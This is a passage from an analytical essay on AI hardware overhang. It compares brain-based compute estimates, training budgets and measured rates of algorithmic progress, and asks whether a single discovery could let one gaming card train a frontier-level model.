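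Language models provide some evidence for each side. They store more facts than any person knows in a few hundred gigabytes, which suggests that knowledge does not need 100 terabytes. But they also need far more training data than a person does. Cannell (2023), in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, estimates that a person takes in the equivalent of about 10 billion tokens in a lifetime, and that GPT-3 trained on 50 times as much. On this view, a small network needs much more experience than a large one to reach a similar level. Byrnes partly agrees, writing in the 2024 corrections that a system may need a lot of spare capacity while it learns, to keep track of many ideas that turn out to be wrong, and that its makers can then compress what it has learned. If so, training would need much more memory than running the finished system.

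If Cannell is right, the scenario fails for a single gaming card, but the overhang remains. A data center with 1,250 H100s could hold one such mind, and at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per copy it would have enough processing power for thousands of copies that share the same parameters. People with access to a data center could therefore still see a sudden jump in capability, but others could not.

### Higher and lower guesses

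The public Metaculus question *What will the necessary computational power to replicate human mental capability* (2019) collects guesses about the same quantity. When Byrnes wrote in January 2023, the median of 108 forecasters was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, thousands of times more than one RTX 4090 provides. By November 2025, the median of 127 forecasters had fallen to 9.9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

Forecasts vary enormously around the median. In February 2025, the Metaculus community gave a 25 percent chance that the requirement was below 3.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and a 25 percent chance that it was above 3.1 × 10¹⁹. It gave a 7 percent chance to less than 10¹², which any modern gaming card could supply.

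The question, *How many FLOPS for human-level AGI?* (Aguirre, 2019), also covers different achievements, namely a simulated brain, an AI that passes a strict Turing test, or a computer that matches human intelligence in some other way. A faithful brain simulation could take far more arithmetic than an efficient AI. Byrnes suggests the median may also be high because a huge language model might meet the question's standard by brute force without being able to do von Neumann's work. In the comments, Byrnes found only one specific argument for such high numbers, and rejected it.

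At the other extreme, Eliezer Yudkowsky says in a discussion Byrnes quotes that a superintelligence could probably run a human-equivalent mind on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. He thinks human programmers might eventually manage it on a home computer from 1995, which did perhaps 10⁸ operations a second. Byrnes knows of no written argument for either claim and doubts the first, since a 286 can address only 16 megabytes of memory. Yudkowsky also thinks people might need a hundred or even a thousand years to come close to the 1995 figure, so it matters little for a forecast of the next decade or two.

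The table applies these estimates to the hardware counted earlier, about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP/s in desktop gaming cards and 4.2 × 10²² FLOP/s in data-center chips. It uses peak 16-bit speeds and does not account for memory.

| Estimate | FLOP/s per AI | RTX 4090s per AI | Copies on all gaming cards | Copies on all data-center chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | 10¹⁴ | 0.6 | 80 million | 420 million |
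| Carlsmith, central | 10¹⁵ | 6 | 8 million | 42 million |
| Carlsmith, high; Metaculus, 2025 | 10¹⁷ | 600 | 80,000 | 420,000 |
| Metaculus, 2023 | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 1,800 | 27,000 | 140,000 |
| Carlsmith, less than 10% chance of needing more | 10²¹ | 6 million | 8 | 42 |

In every row, existing hardware could run at least a few copies, and in most rows it could run thousands or millions. Judging by the brain comparison, the world very likely has enough arithmetic capacity to run human-level AI, but the estimates differ on whether one person's PC would be enough.

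Today's language models provide another check on the lower rows. At 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, a model that uses 500 billion parameters per token and writes 50 tokens a second needs 5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. So one copy of a very large language model already uses about as much computation as Byrnes estimates a human-level AI needs. It would have to be 2,000 times larger or faster to use 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. This makes the estimates near 10¹⁴ or 10¹⁵ more believable than the Metaculus median, at least for work a person could do at a keyboard.

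### Training for one human lifetime

The brain also gives an estimate of training compute, because a person learns everything they know within one lifetime. If the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and a competent engineer is 20 years old, the sum is:

10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 20 years × 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds per year ≈ 6 × 10²² FLOP

An RTX 4090 running constantly at its 32-bit peak would need 24 years. Finishing in two weeks would take about 630 cards. Using 16-bit arithmetic would halve both numbers, but real training runs reach only a third to a half of peak speed, so 24 years is, if anything, a little optimistic.

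Byrnes claims that if one gaming PC can run human-level AI, and if training takes only about 20 times as much computation as a year of running, then people could train it from scratch on "abundant and untraceable hardware". The arithmetic supports this for a few hundred gaming cards, but for a single card only if the AI needs much less than 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. It would need that little if Byrnes's unexplained factor of 100, the least certain number in his estimate, is real. The brain's work would then take only 10¹² FLOP/s, a lifetime of learning would take 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and one RTX 4090 could finish in about three months.

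Fitting 20 years of experience into two weeks would also require learning about 500 times faster than a person. Either one mind would have to run at 500 times human speed, spread over hundreds of cards that constantly exchange data, or hundreds of copies would have to learn different things and then combine what they learned. The new algorithm might not allow either. The AI would have to learn from recordings, text or simulations, because events in the real world can't be sped up.

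Cannell's estimate is much harder for gaming cards to match because it includes memory traffic. Cannell estimates that in 30 years a brain performs 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP and moves the same number of bytes in and out of memory. At 10¹² bytes a second, an RTX 4090 would need over 3,000 years to move even the lower amount.

### Cotra's anchors and today's training runs

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy built a forecast on several such comparisons, called biological anchors. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that Cotra treated the brain as proof that a certain amount of computation can "train" a general intelligence, and considered six ways to estimate that amount. One of these, the lifetime anchor, counts the computation a brain does while a person grows up. At Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in 30 years. That is 15 times the earlier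 total, because the brain estimate is ten times higher and the period is 1.5 times as long.

The evolution anchor counts all the computation that animals' nervous systems have done since the first neurons. Scott Alexander explains the estimate in an essay reposted as Astral Codex Ten Scene Wiki's *GPT-3*. Animals with neurons have existed for about 10¹⁶ seconds, with about 10²⁰ alive at any time, each doing about 10⁵ FLOP/s, which multiplies to 10⁴¹ FLOP. The calculation treats every animal as a nematode, a tiny worm, because larger animals are too few to change the total much. According to the French AI safety center CeSIA, Cotra gave this anchor a weight of 10 percent.

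Alexander considers the evolution anchor useful only as an extreme upper bound, since much of evolution had nothing to do with producing human intelligence. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor of Ajeya Cotra* questions whether it is an upper bound. Evolution needed a world for the animals to live in, so repeating it on computers would require simulating that world too. That could take far more computation than feeding text to a language model. Rerunning evolution might therefore take more than 10⁴¹ FLOP.

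Cotra's remaining anchors are based on how the computation needed for training grows with the size of a neural network. As Alexander summarizes them in Astral Codex Ten Scene Wiki's *Moore’s Law*, a program needing 10¹⁶ FLOP/s to run would take about 10³³ FLOP to train.

Frontier labs rarely publish their training compute, but outside estimates for Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, are around 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In December 2025 the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2025) gave an 81 percent chance that a US developer would train a model with at least 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027. A single data center with 300,000 H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days.

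| Training run or anchor | FLOP | Time on 1,000 RTX 4090s at 32-bit peak |
|---|---|---|
| One lifetime (10¹⁴ FLOP/s for 20 years) | 6 × 10²² | 9 days |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10²³ | 6 weeks |
| One lifetime (10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 30 years) | 10²⁴ | 5 months |
| Google's PaLM (2022) | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 1 year |
| Grok 4 (2025) | about 5 × 10²⁶ | 190 years |
| Cotra, scaling up a neural network | about 10³³ | 400 million years |
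| Cotra, evolution | 10⁴¹ | 40 million billion years |

Training runs passed the lower lifetime estimate in 2020 and the higher one by 2022. Training Grok 4 took about 8,000 times the lower estimate. If a learning algorithm as efficient as the brain's exists, researchers have had enough computation to use it for years. This is the best reason to take a training overhang seriously. It also shows how much today's methods differ from the brain's, since a person learns to speak, plan and do research with a small fraction of Grok 4's training compute.

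Cannell partly explains the difference by slow memory, which does not require a secret algorithm. GPUs do 100 to 1,000 FLOP for every byte they fetch, so training GPT-4, the largest model when Cannell wrote in 2023, used as many FLOP as a human lifetime but far fewer memory operations. At the same ratio, training Grok 4 moved between 5 × 10²³ and 5 × 10²⁴ bytes. That is within Cannell's range for a human lifetime, so slow memory now explains less of the difference.

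If the evolution anchor were right, there would be no overhang in training. All the world's gaming cards and AI chips, running together at peak speed, would need about 60 billion years to perform 10⁴¹ FLOP. They would need more than 600 years to perform even 10³³ FLOP.

### The ratio of training to running

An engineer's first 20 years take about 20 times as much brain activity as one year of work. Byrnes contrasts this with an estimate by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, that the same ratio for AI might be "several hundred million". Byrnes believes Karnofsky extrapolated this from language models.

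Current models fall between the two. In the earlier example, training a language model took as much computation as generating 45 trillion tokens. A copy that writes 10 tokens a second, about the speed Cannell estimates for human thought, produces 316 million tokens in a year, so the training computation could run about 140,000 copies for a year. Karnofsky's figure is for future systems that need far more training for their size. Similarly, Cotra's 10³³ FLOP of training equals about three billion years of running at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

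Carl Shulman has proposed that the brain's low ratio is an accident of biology. According to the scaling laws for language models, a network as large as the brain would ideally train for millions of years, but animals die long before that, so evolution produced a large network that learns quickly from little experience. Byrnes sees some truth in this but doubts that it explains most of the difference, partly because Byrnes thinks that the brain's memory is much smaller than its number of synapses suggests and that its learning algorithm is too unlike a language model's for the same scaling laws to apply.

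The ratio determines how many copies the training machines can run once they finish training:

copies = ratio ÷ length of training in years

After 100 days of training, the hardware can run 73 copies of the AI if the ratio is 20, the half million copies of the earlier example if it is 140,000, and over a billion if it is 300 million. A low ratio makes it much easier to train the AI on gaming cards, but hobbyists who did so could run only dozens of copies. A large company with the same algorithm could run millions, because it owns far more hardware than the training needs.

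Byrnes doubts that the ratio matters much for regulation. Even if only a few companies could afford to train such an AI, Byrnes expects the trained parameters to leak eventually, and adapting an existing model takes far less computation than training a new one.

### Limits of the brain comparison

The roboticist Hans Moravec used this method to predict human-level AI in 2010, estimating that matching the brain would take 10¹³ operations per second. Computers reached that speed on time, but human-level AI did not arrive. According to Alexander, Cotra would say that Moravec counted the computation needed to run the program but not the much larger amount needed to train it. Yudkowsky objects to the method itself. The brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody would expect AI to arrive when computers match the brain's energy efficiency, and he sees no better reason to expect it when they match its operations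 per second.

The objection counts against using the brain to predict when human-level AI will arrive. It counts less against the claim that a certain amount of computation is enough for such AI, because that claim only requires that a computer could in principle do what neurons do. Carlsmith doesn't forecast when anyone will write the software, and stresses that it may be very hard to create.

Karnofsky defends Cotra's method in Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI* as the best available way to estimate when AI could transform the world, though he admits it has little track record. But the method averages over anchors that range from about 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹ FLOP, so the result depends mostly on the weight given to each. Measurements of the brain can't determine those weights, because they depend on how good an algorithm people will find.

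The lifetime estimate also leaves out what a baby inherits. Evolution shaped the brain's wiring and learning rules over hundreds of millions of years, and an AI developer has to find substitutes for them. Byrnes thinks a small team could do this by trial and error, but his argument depends on whether intelligence has a simple core. Trial and error also takes computation. If each trial takes a full lifetime of 6 × 10²² FLOP, a group with 630 RTX 4090s could make 26 attempts a year at best. A lab could make 16,000 attempts by giving up a single training run of 10²⁷ FLOP. Unless small experiments are enough to find the right design, the owners of data centers are much more likely to find it first.

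## Measuring how much better algorithms have made old hardware

Better algorithms reduce the denominator of the overhang ratio. The most direct way to measure this is to run new software on an old computer. If the computer can do something nobody could make it do when it was new, it had an overhang.

### Chess on a 1994 desktop

In 1997 IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue, which had 480 special chess chips, beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), a forum user called hippke estimated how small a computer could have done the same with modern software. Stockfish 8, one of the strongest conventional chess programs, played 10,000 matches against older programs and against versions of itself limited to fewer positions. hippke then converted the number of positions into the speeds of old processors. Stockfish needed 68 million instructions per second to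 reach Kasparov's rating of 2,850, slightly less than the 70 million that the 486 chip in a 1994 desktop PC ran.

A PC from three years before the match could therefore have played at Kasparov's level if it had run Stockfish. Modern software was worth at most a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computation, or slightly more than ten years of hardware improvement. But hippke didn't use a real 486, and gave the program the same amount of memory throughout, which may be unrealistic for very old machines.

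The advantage was smaller on the even slower 386 PCs, because a very slow computer can't do much with any program. For the same reason, hippke expects the gain from better chess software on old machines to stay below 1,000-fold.

Neural-network chess programs lost more of their strength on slow machines. Leela Chess Zero, the one hippke tried, reached a rating of about 3,000 on a 200-megahertz Pentium, and Stockfish reached the same rating with about half the computation. Leela judges positions by running a neural network, which is fast on a GPU but slow on an old processor, and a large network may not fit in an old computer's memory. As hippke points out, if advanced AI depends on parts that existing machines lack, the overhang is smaller until manufacturers have sold enough of those parts.

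The reverse test runs an old program on new hardware. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), hippke first tried Rebel 6, a program from the 1990s, but it lost all 1,000 games against a current Stockfish, so the gap couldn't be measured. hippke then compared two versions of Stockfish, which were more closely matched. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed 32 times as much computation to equal Stockfish 13, from 2021, so the computation needed for equal play halved about every 19 months.

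Over the same eight years, desktop processors costing under $1,000 became about eight times faster at running Stockfish. Giving the old version eight times the computation closed 30 to 50 percent of the rating gap, depending on which rating list hippke used. Better algorithms account for the rest. hippke tested only fast games of 30 seconds or less.

### Other problems with exact answers

Algorithms have made similar progress in fields other than chess. A 2013 survey by Grace, quoted in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), also covered Go, physics simulations and SAT solvers, which look for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. In these fields, algorithms had contributed roughly 50 to 100 percent as much as hardware. Progress was mostly gradual, without large jumps. Grace considered the figures optimistic, partly because people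 pay more attention to problems on which progress is fast.

The largest gain Hernandez and Brown know of in this period was in mixed-integer programming, a type of optimization that companies use for tasks such as scheduling. On the same hardware, commercial programs doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years. That is about 19 doublings, or more than 500,000-fold, while hardware improved about 1,500-fold. The benchmark's designer ran a company that sells such programs, so he had a reason to show large gains. If the figure is even roughly right, computers at the start of the period had an enormous overhang for this task, but programmers took two decades to develop the software that used it.

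### Image recognition

For neural networks, the usual measure is the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute the old method would need to match the new one. Hernandez and Brown measured it for image recognition by training later networks until they matched the accuracy of AlexNet, which set off the wave of interest in neural networks in 2012.

| Network | Training compute saved, relative to AlexNet | Gain over the previous record |
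|---|---|---|
| GoogleNet | 4.3-fold | 4.3-fold |
| MobileNet v1 | 11-fold | 2.6-fold |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 21-fold | 1.9-fold |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 25-fold | 1.2-fold |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 44-fold | 1.8-fold |

The total gain of 44-fold in seven years is equivalent to doubling every 16 months. Chips improved about 11-fold in the same time, at the original pace of Moore's law. Most of EfficientNet's reduction in computation came from learning in fewer passes through the training images. It needed 1/22 as many passes as AlexNet, and each pass took half the arithmetic.

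These totals depend on how the networks were trained. AlexNet's accuracy hardly improved in the last third of its training, and stopping it earlier would have cut the 44-fold gain to 30-fold. A small change to the training schedule often raised the measured efficiency of the newer networks by a factor of two to four.

### Language models and the threefold estimate

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The paper uses data from published models to fit a formula relating a model's errors to its size, training data and date. The formula assumes that better algorithms multiply the value of both size and data at a constant exponential rate. In the best fit, the compute needed for the same performance halved every eight months, a nearly threefold improvement each year. Later papers quote a 22,000-fold improvement for 2012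 to 2023, which would take a little under ten years at that rate.

The estimate is very uncertain. Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives a 95 percent interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year, based on updated data. Ho also accepts Parker Whitfill's criticism that the formula wrongly treats all labs as equally skilled at any given time. The true rate could therefore be as much as nine times slower.

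Ho adds a reason to doubt that so much progress came from new algorithms. GPT-2 appeared in 2019 and DeepSeek-V3 almost six years later. At tenfold a year, Ho's own best guess for recent algorithmic progress, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, yet the two models have similar designs. Ho thinks the likely explanations are better training data and a few algorithms whose benefit grows with the size of the training run.

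### Gains that grow with scale

An algorithmic improvement is scale-dependent if its compute-equivalent gain grows with the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) argues that a few such improvements account for most of the 22,000-fold gain.

The researchers began with ablations, experiments that undo one change at a time and measure how much more compute the model then needs. They used a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's large language models, with 3.6 million parameters. Moving the step that rescales the numbers inside each layer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.87, a better method of adjusting the parameters by 1.67, and a better way of marking word order by 1.44. New learning-rate schedules reduced it by less than 5 percent.

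The gains also overlap. Judging by the separate tests, four of the changes should together give a 3.55-fold gain, but undoing all four at once removed only a 1.33-fold gain. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would run worse than it did in the Model T because the other parts don't suit it. Testing one change at a time therefore exaggerates how much each change contributed.

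Together, the changes they tested, including the switch to the Transformer from the LSTM (the standard language network before 2017), gave less than a tenfold gain at this small scale. Changes they took from other papers gave less than another tenfold, so the total is less than 100-fold, far below 22,000-fold.

To see what happens in larger runs, they trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text. For both kinds of network, the loss falls toward a floor of about 1.9 according to a power law:

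loss − 1.9 = a × C^(−α)

Here C is the training compute, and a and α are constants that depend on the algorithm. Setting the losses of an old and a new algorithm equal gives the compute-equivalent gain:

gain = constant × C^(α_new / α_old − 1)

If the two exponents are equal, the gain is the same at every scale. If the new exponent is a third larger than the old one, the gain grows as the cube root of the compute, so a thousandfold increase in compute raises the gain tenfold.

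The Transformer's exponent was clearly larger than the LSTM's. Its gain over the LSTM was 7.9-fold in the smallest comparison, at around 10¹⁵ FLOP, and rose to 29-fold and then 77-fold with more compute. Other estimates are similar or lower. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated a 60-fold gain, and Sanderson and colleagues' *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) estimated 20- to 50-fold at around 10¹⁹ FLOP. The later improvements to the Transformer hardly changed its exponent.

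The other big scale-dependent change corrected how developers divided compute between model size and training data. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI recommended using most of any extra compute for larger models. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind showed with their Chinchilla model that developers should increase model size and training data at the same rate. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports that the two recipes are about equally good at 10²⁰ FLOP, and that the newer one is about ten or more times as efficient in the largest runs.

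### What a single card gains

Gundlach and colleagues revised their paper in November 2026 and now estimate the gain over an LSTM at about 20-fold for a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP and 3,360-fold for a typical notable model of 2023. The 2023 estimate ranges from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, depending on the assumptions. Many writers still quote the figures from the first version, which were 6,930-fold for 2023 and 21,400-fold for 2025. Forethought contrasts the 21,400-fold figure with a gain of only 155-fold if compute stays at 10¹⁸ FLOP.

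Running at a third to a half of its peak speed, an RTX 4090 does between 1 × 10²⁰ and 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a month. The revised paper's two totals give a rough estimate of the gain at that scale. Its first version put a typical notable run of 2023 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. If the gain follows a power law between the two points, the exponent is 0.364:

gain ≈ 20 × (C ÷ 10¹⁶)^0.364

| Training compute (FLOP) | Time on one RTX 4090 at 40 percent of peak | Gain over an LSTM by 2023 |
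|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 2.5 minutes | about 20-fold |
| 10¹⁸ | 4 hours | about 110-fold |
| 10²⁰ | 2.5 weeks | about 570-fold |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 6 years | 3,360-fold |

By this estimate, someone with one card got about a sixth of the benefit that a large developer did. The 570-fold gain is still substantial, but most of it came from the switch to the Transformer in 2017, so someone who already used a Transformer gained far less. The 2022 correction gave almost no benefit on a training run of this size.

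This also explains how measured progress can continue when nobody invents anything. Suppose developers keep training the same modern Transformer with more compute each year. According to Gundlach and colleagues, its efficiency relative to an LSTM would grow by 63 percent a year, and its efficiency relative to an ordinary Transformer would not grow at all. A forecaster who reads the 63 percent as a stream of new discoveries, and then applies it to a gaming card whose training budget is fixed, will expect far too much. (The same reasoning bears on proposals to cap the size of training runs.)

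The extrapolation is the weak point. Epoch AI notes that the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, and less than 10¹⁷ for LSTMs, while the conclusions extend to 10²³. The exponents may change over that range. Gundlach and colleagues concede that few people have studied how best to scale up LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. The older method of adjusting a Transformer's parameters also looked far worse than its successor until researchers found the right settings.

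However, scale may matter even more than Gundlach and colleagues found. Many recent models use a mixture of experts, a design that divides the network into many parts and uses only a few for each token. Gundlach and colleagues count this as a gain of at most twofold at any scale. Forethought cites two papers in which the gain grows with compute, though their estimates of its size differ widely. One estimate is 7-fold at 10²² FLOP, and the other is 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP, a much smaller run.

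Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which produced today's reasoning models, may also require models above a certain size. A model learns from it only if it sometimes solves the problems, and a very small model may almost never do so. Forethought considers the evidence suggestive but not conclusive.

### Better data

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, gives a more direct measurement at close to the budget of one card. The experimenters took a public training recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models with different combinations of recipe and text. The largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, about two days on an RTX 4090. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

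Over the six years, better recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain and better data a 12-fold gain. Multiplied together, those would come to 44-fold, but changing both at once gave only 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year. A gain of threefold a year would have come to more than 700-fold over the same period.

The data improved because researchers learned to filter it. The 2019 collection held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The 2025 collection drew on the whole web and used a trained classifier to pick the text most likely to help. Small models benefit most from filtering because they have little capacity to spare for useless text. Forethought cites a paper that found it is best not to filter when there is enough compute. So better data may help the owner of a gaming card more than a large lab, the opposite of what happened with the Transformer.

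The experiment left out several things that could raise the total, including text written by other models and everything after the first stage of training. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that data explains most of the progress at the big labs too, but gives some evidence that algorithms have recently begun to contribute more. Its examples are reinforcement learning, new designs from DeepSeek and Google, and Muon, a new method for adjusting a model's parameters.

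### The 600-fold drop in the cost of GPT-2

Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) also concludes that the threefold estimate is misleading. In Byrnes's account, the Transformer made a huge difference, and improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have together added perhaps tenfold, or about 30 percent a year. Byrnes gives no figure for the methods that let models handle long texts, but thinks they were probably very important.

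Byrnes separately counts engineering that gets more work out of a given chip. This can bring a 20-fold gain if the first attempt was careless, but the gain is limited because a chip can't exceed 100 percent of its peak speed and quantization can't go below one bit per parameter.

Without this separation, it is easy to count the same gain twice. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress was about fourfold a year. Byrnes, who admits to having no experience training language models, suspects that this includes work that only preserves the value of new hardware. Suppose a company buys more chips, problems connecting them cut its use of them from 60 to 40 percent of peak, and its engineers bring it back to 60. If the company calls the repair a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain and also counts all the new chips at full value, it has counted the same improvement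 twice.

As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small open project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. OpenAI's training of GPT-2 in 2019 cost about $43,000. By early 2026 nanochat matched GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests after three hours on eight H100s, at a cost of $73. That is a 600-fold reduction in seven years, which Byrnes guesses might break down as follows:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
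|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Engineering for the particular chips | 2.5 |
| Better data | 8 |
| Total | 600 |

Excluding the effect of cheaper hardware, the gain is 100-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. This is fairly close to the 1.57-fold a year measured in the small-model experiment, which did not include engineering for particular chips.

Nanochat's training run took 24 H100-hours. One RTX 4090, a gaming card with a sixth of the H100's speed, could do the same work in six days if memory didn't slow it down. So a hobbyist can now train a model at home in about a week that is as good as GPT-2, which cost a leading lab $43,000 to train in 2019. But GPT-2 is far weaker than the models that labs train today.

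### Catching up with existing models

Estimated rates are much higher when they measure how quickly developers can match a capability that someone else has already reached. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by MIRI, a research institute that works on AI risk, Aaron Scher sorted models from 2023 to 2025 by their scores on an index of ten benchmarks. For each score level, he found the models that had reached it with the least training compute so far and drew a line through them.

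The median line fell 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. Scher's overall guess for the next year was 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200. Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba fit the pattern. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and beat it with about a tenth of the training compute, a rate of roughly 40-fold a year. However, the newer model takes more compute to use because it writes long chains of reasoning before it answers.

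A reader objected that the result depended largely on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. The reader argued that their makers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could match them with much less. When Scher removed both models, the weighted average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The reader then withdrew that part of the objection.

The deeper problem is that the lines fall at very different rates, from about twofold a year to 30,000-fold. Grok 3 set the starting point of the fastest line, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less compute. The difference came from Anthropic already having better methods than xAI, not from a tenfold improvement in algorithms that week. In a more extreme example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of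 the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to a 244-million-fold gain in a year.

Catch-up rates also include the effect of distillation. Epoch AI describes an early case, DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the original model's ability with 3 percent of its training compute, not counting the compute used to train the original. Byrnes thinks distillation is also the main reason the cost of running a model of a given quality has fallen so fast.

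In February 2026, Epoch AI guessed that algorithms were improving about tenfold a year, counting all stages of training, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 50-fold.

### How long ordinary progress would take

We can use these rates to estimate how long it would take before one card could train today's best AI in a month. Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 5 million times the roughly 10²⁰ FLOP a card can do in a month. Closing that gap would take log(5,000,000) ÷ log(yearly gain) years.

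| Estimate | Yearly gain | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | 1.57-fold | 34 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 3-fold | 14 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 10-fold | 7 |
| MIRI, median | 16-fold | 6 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | 4 |

The slowest rate is the only one measured on runs about the size a card can manage, though it leaves out reasoning and distillation. The fastest rates depend partly on distillation, so they apply only after someone has trained the larger model. These faster rates suggest that gaming cards could follow several years behind the big labs, but not that hobbyists could get ahead of the labs.

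All five rows also depend on a rate continuing far beyond the range anyone has observed. The catch-up data cover only about two years and come mostly from models that used thousands of times more compute than a card can supply in a month. Below some size, a network may be unable to hold the knowledge in Grok 4, however good its training. Chess programs reached a similar limit on the 386.

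## Judging whether one discovery could close the gap

At the rates measured so far, better algorithms would take between 4 and 34 years to let one gaming card train a model like Grok 4 in a month. For a sudden jump, a single discovery would have to supply most of the 5-million-fold gain this requires. The largest step researchers have measured in language models, the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer, gave a 77-fold gain at the largest scale Gundlach and colleagues tested. Three gains of that size multiply to about 460,000 and four to 35 million, so the new algorithm would have to match between three and four such steps combined.

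Most improvements are much smaller. Muon, a recent method for adjusting a model's parameters, cut the training time in a public contest to train a small language model quickly from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, a 1.26-fold gain. The forum post *An apple picking model for AI R&D* counts it among the deeper human contributions to that contest. Closing the gap would take 67 gains of that size. People who think one discovery could close it are therefore expecting a different kind of algorithm, and their main evidence is the human brain.

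### The argument from the human cortex

Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* argues that a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" exists and that language models don't have it. The argument begins with the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Byrnes describes it as a fairly uniform learning algorithm that starts from random settings and consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. This one structure learns vision, language, movement and reasoning.

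The brain's algorithm can't be very complicated, because the genome has to specify it. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, or 750 megabytes at two bits each, and that covers the whole body. Evolution also had little time to change the design after human ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people used the same brain to invent farming, science and rockets, which had nothing to do with survival on the African savannah.

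Nobody has reproduced this algorithm. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the six layers do. Byrnes points out that a programmer could turn a correct and complete theory into a simulation with all the abilities of a human cortex, but the existing simulations are unimpressive toys. So at least one very powerful learning algorithm is still undiscovered.

Byrnes guesses that an AI using the new algorithm could reach human level with 1,000 times less training compute than language models used in 2022. Google's PaLM, from that year, took 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the new AI would take about 2.5 × 10²¹. An RTX 4090 running at 40 percent of its peak speed would need 14 months to train it, and 30 of them could finish in two weeks if splitting the work caused no slowdown.

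The brain proves that a physical system can learn this well with a modest amount of computation, but it is much weaker evidence that people will find the algorithm in one step. A 750-megabyte genome has room for thousands of separate tricks, and researchers might find them one at a time, each making AI a little better. Byrnes expects the details to come quickly once someone understands the outline, because researchers could then draw on about 100,000 existing papers on the brain.

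The comparison with chimpanzees is also doubtful. According to AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, evolution was not selecting for the things humans now excel at, so their sudden appearance may be weak evidence of how intelligence improves when people deliberately try to improve it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work.) Human success may also owe more to language and shared knowledge than to the individual brain. If so, an AI with a perfect copy of the cortex's algorithm would still have to learn a lot from others before it did anything remarkable.

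Finally, Byrnes assumes that language models will never do things like founding a company and building it into a billion-dollar business on their own. He states this belief without arguing for it in the post. If language models can do such things before a new paradigm arrives, the new paradigm would still make AI cheaper, but the jump in what AI can do would be smaller.

### One missing ingredient

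A related argument is that one discovery could add a missing ability to existing language models. These models already know far more than any person and work much faster. If they lack just one ability that independent research requires, such as retaining what they learn from experience, the first version with that ability added might already be better than any human researcher.

AI Impacts calls a general form of this "uneven skills". To replace a person completely, a machine needs to be good enough at every part of the job, and by the time its worst skill is good enough, its best may be far beyond human level. A self-driving car that is safe in all conditions, for example, might be much better than people at noticing bicycles. But the same thing should happen whenever one kind of system replaces another, and large jumps are still rare. People can also use an incomplete machine and do the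 rest themselves, so much of the benefit arrives early.

AI models may already be gaining the ability to learn from experience through ordinary releases. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou reports Epoch AI's tests of models that played the same board game ten times. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 were the first to improve substantially with practice. If this was the missing ability, two companies have begun to add it. But ten games are a narrow test, and learning a profession over several years might require something these models still lack.

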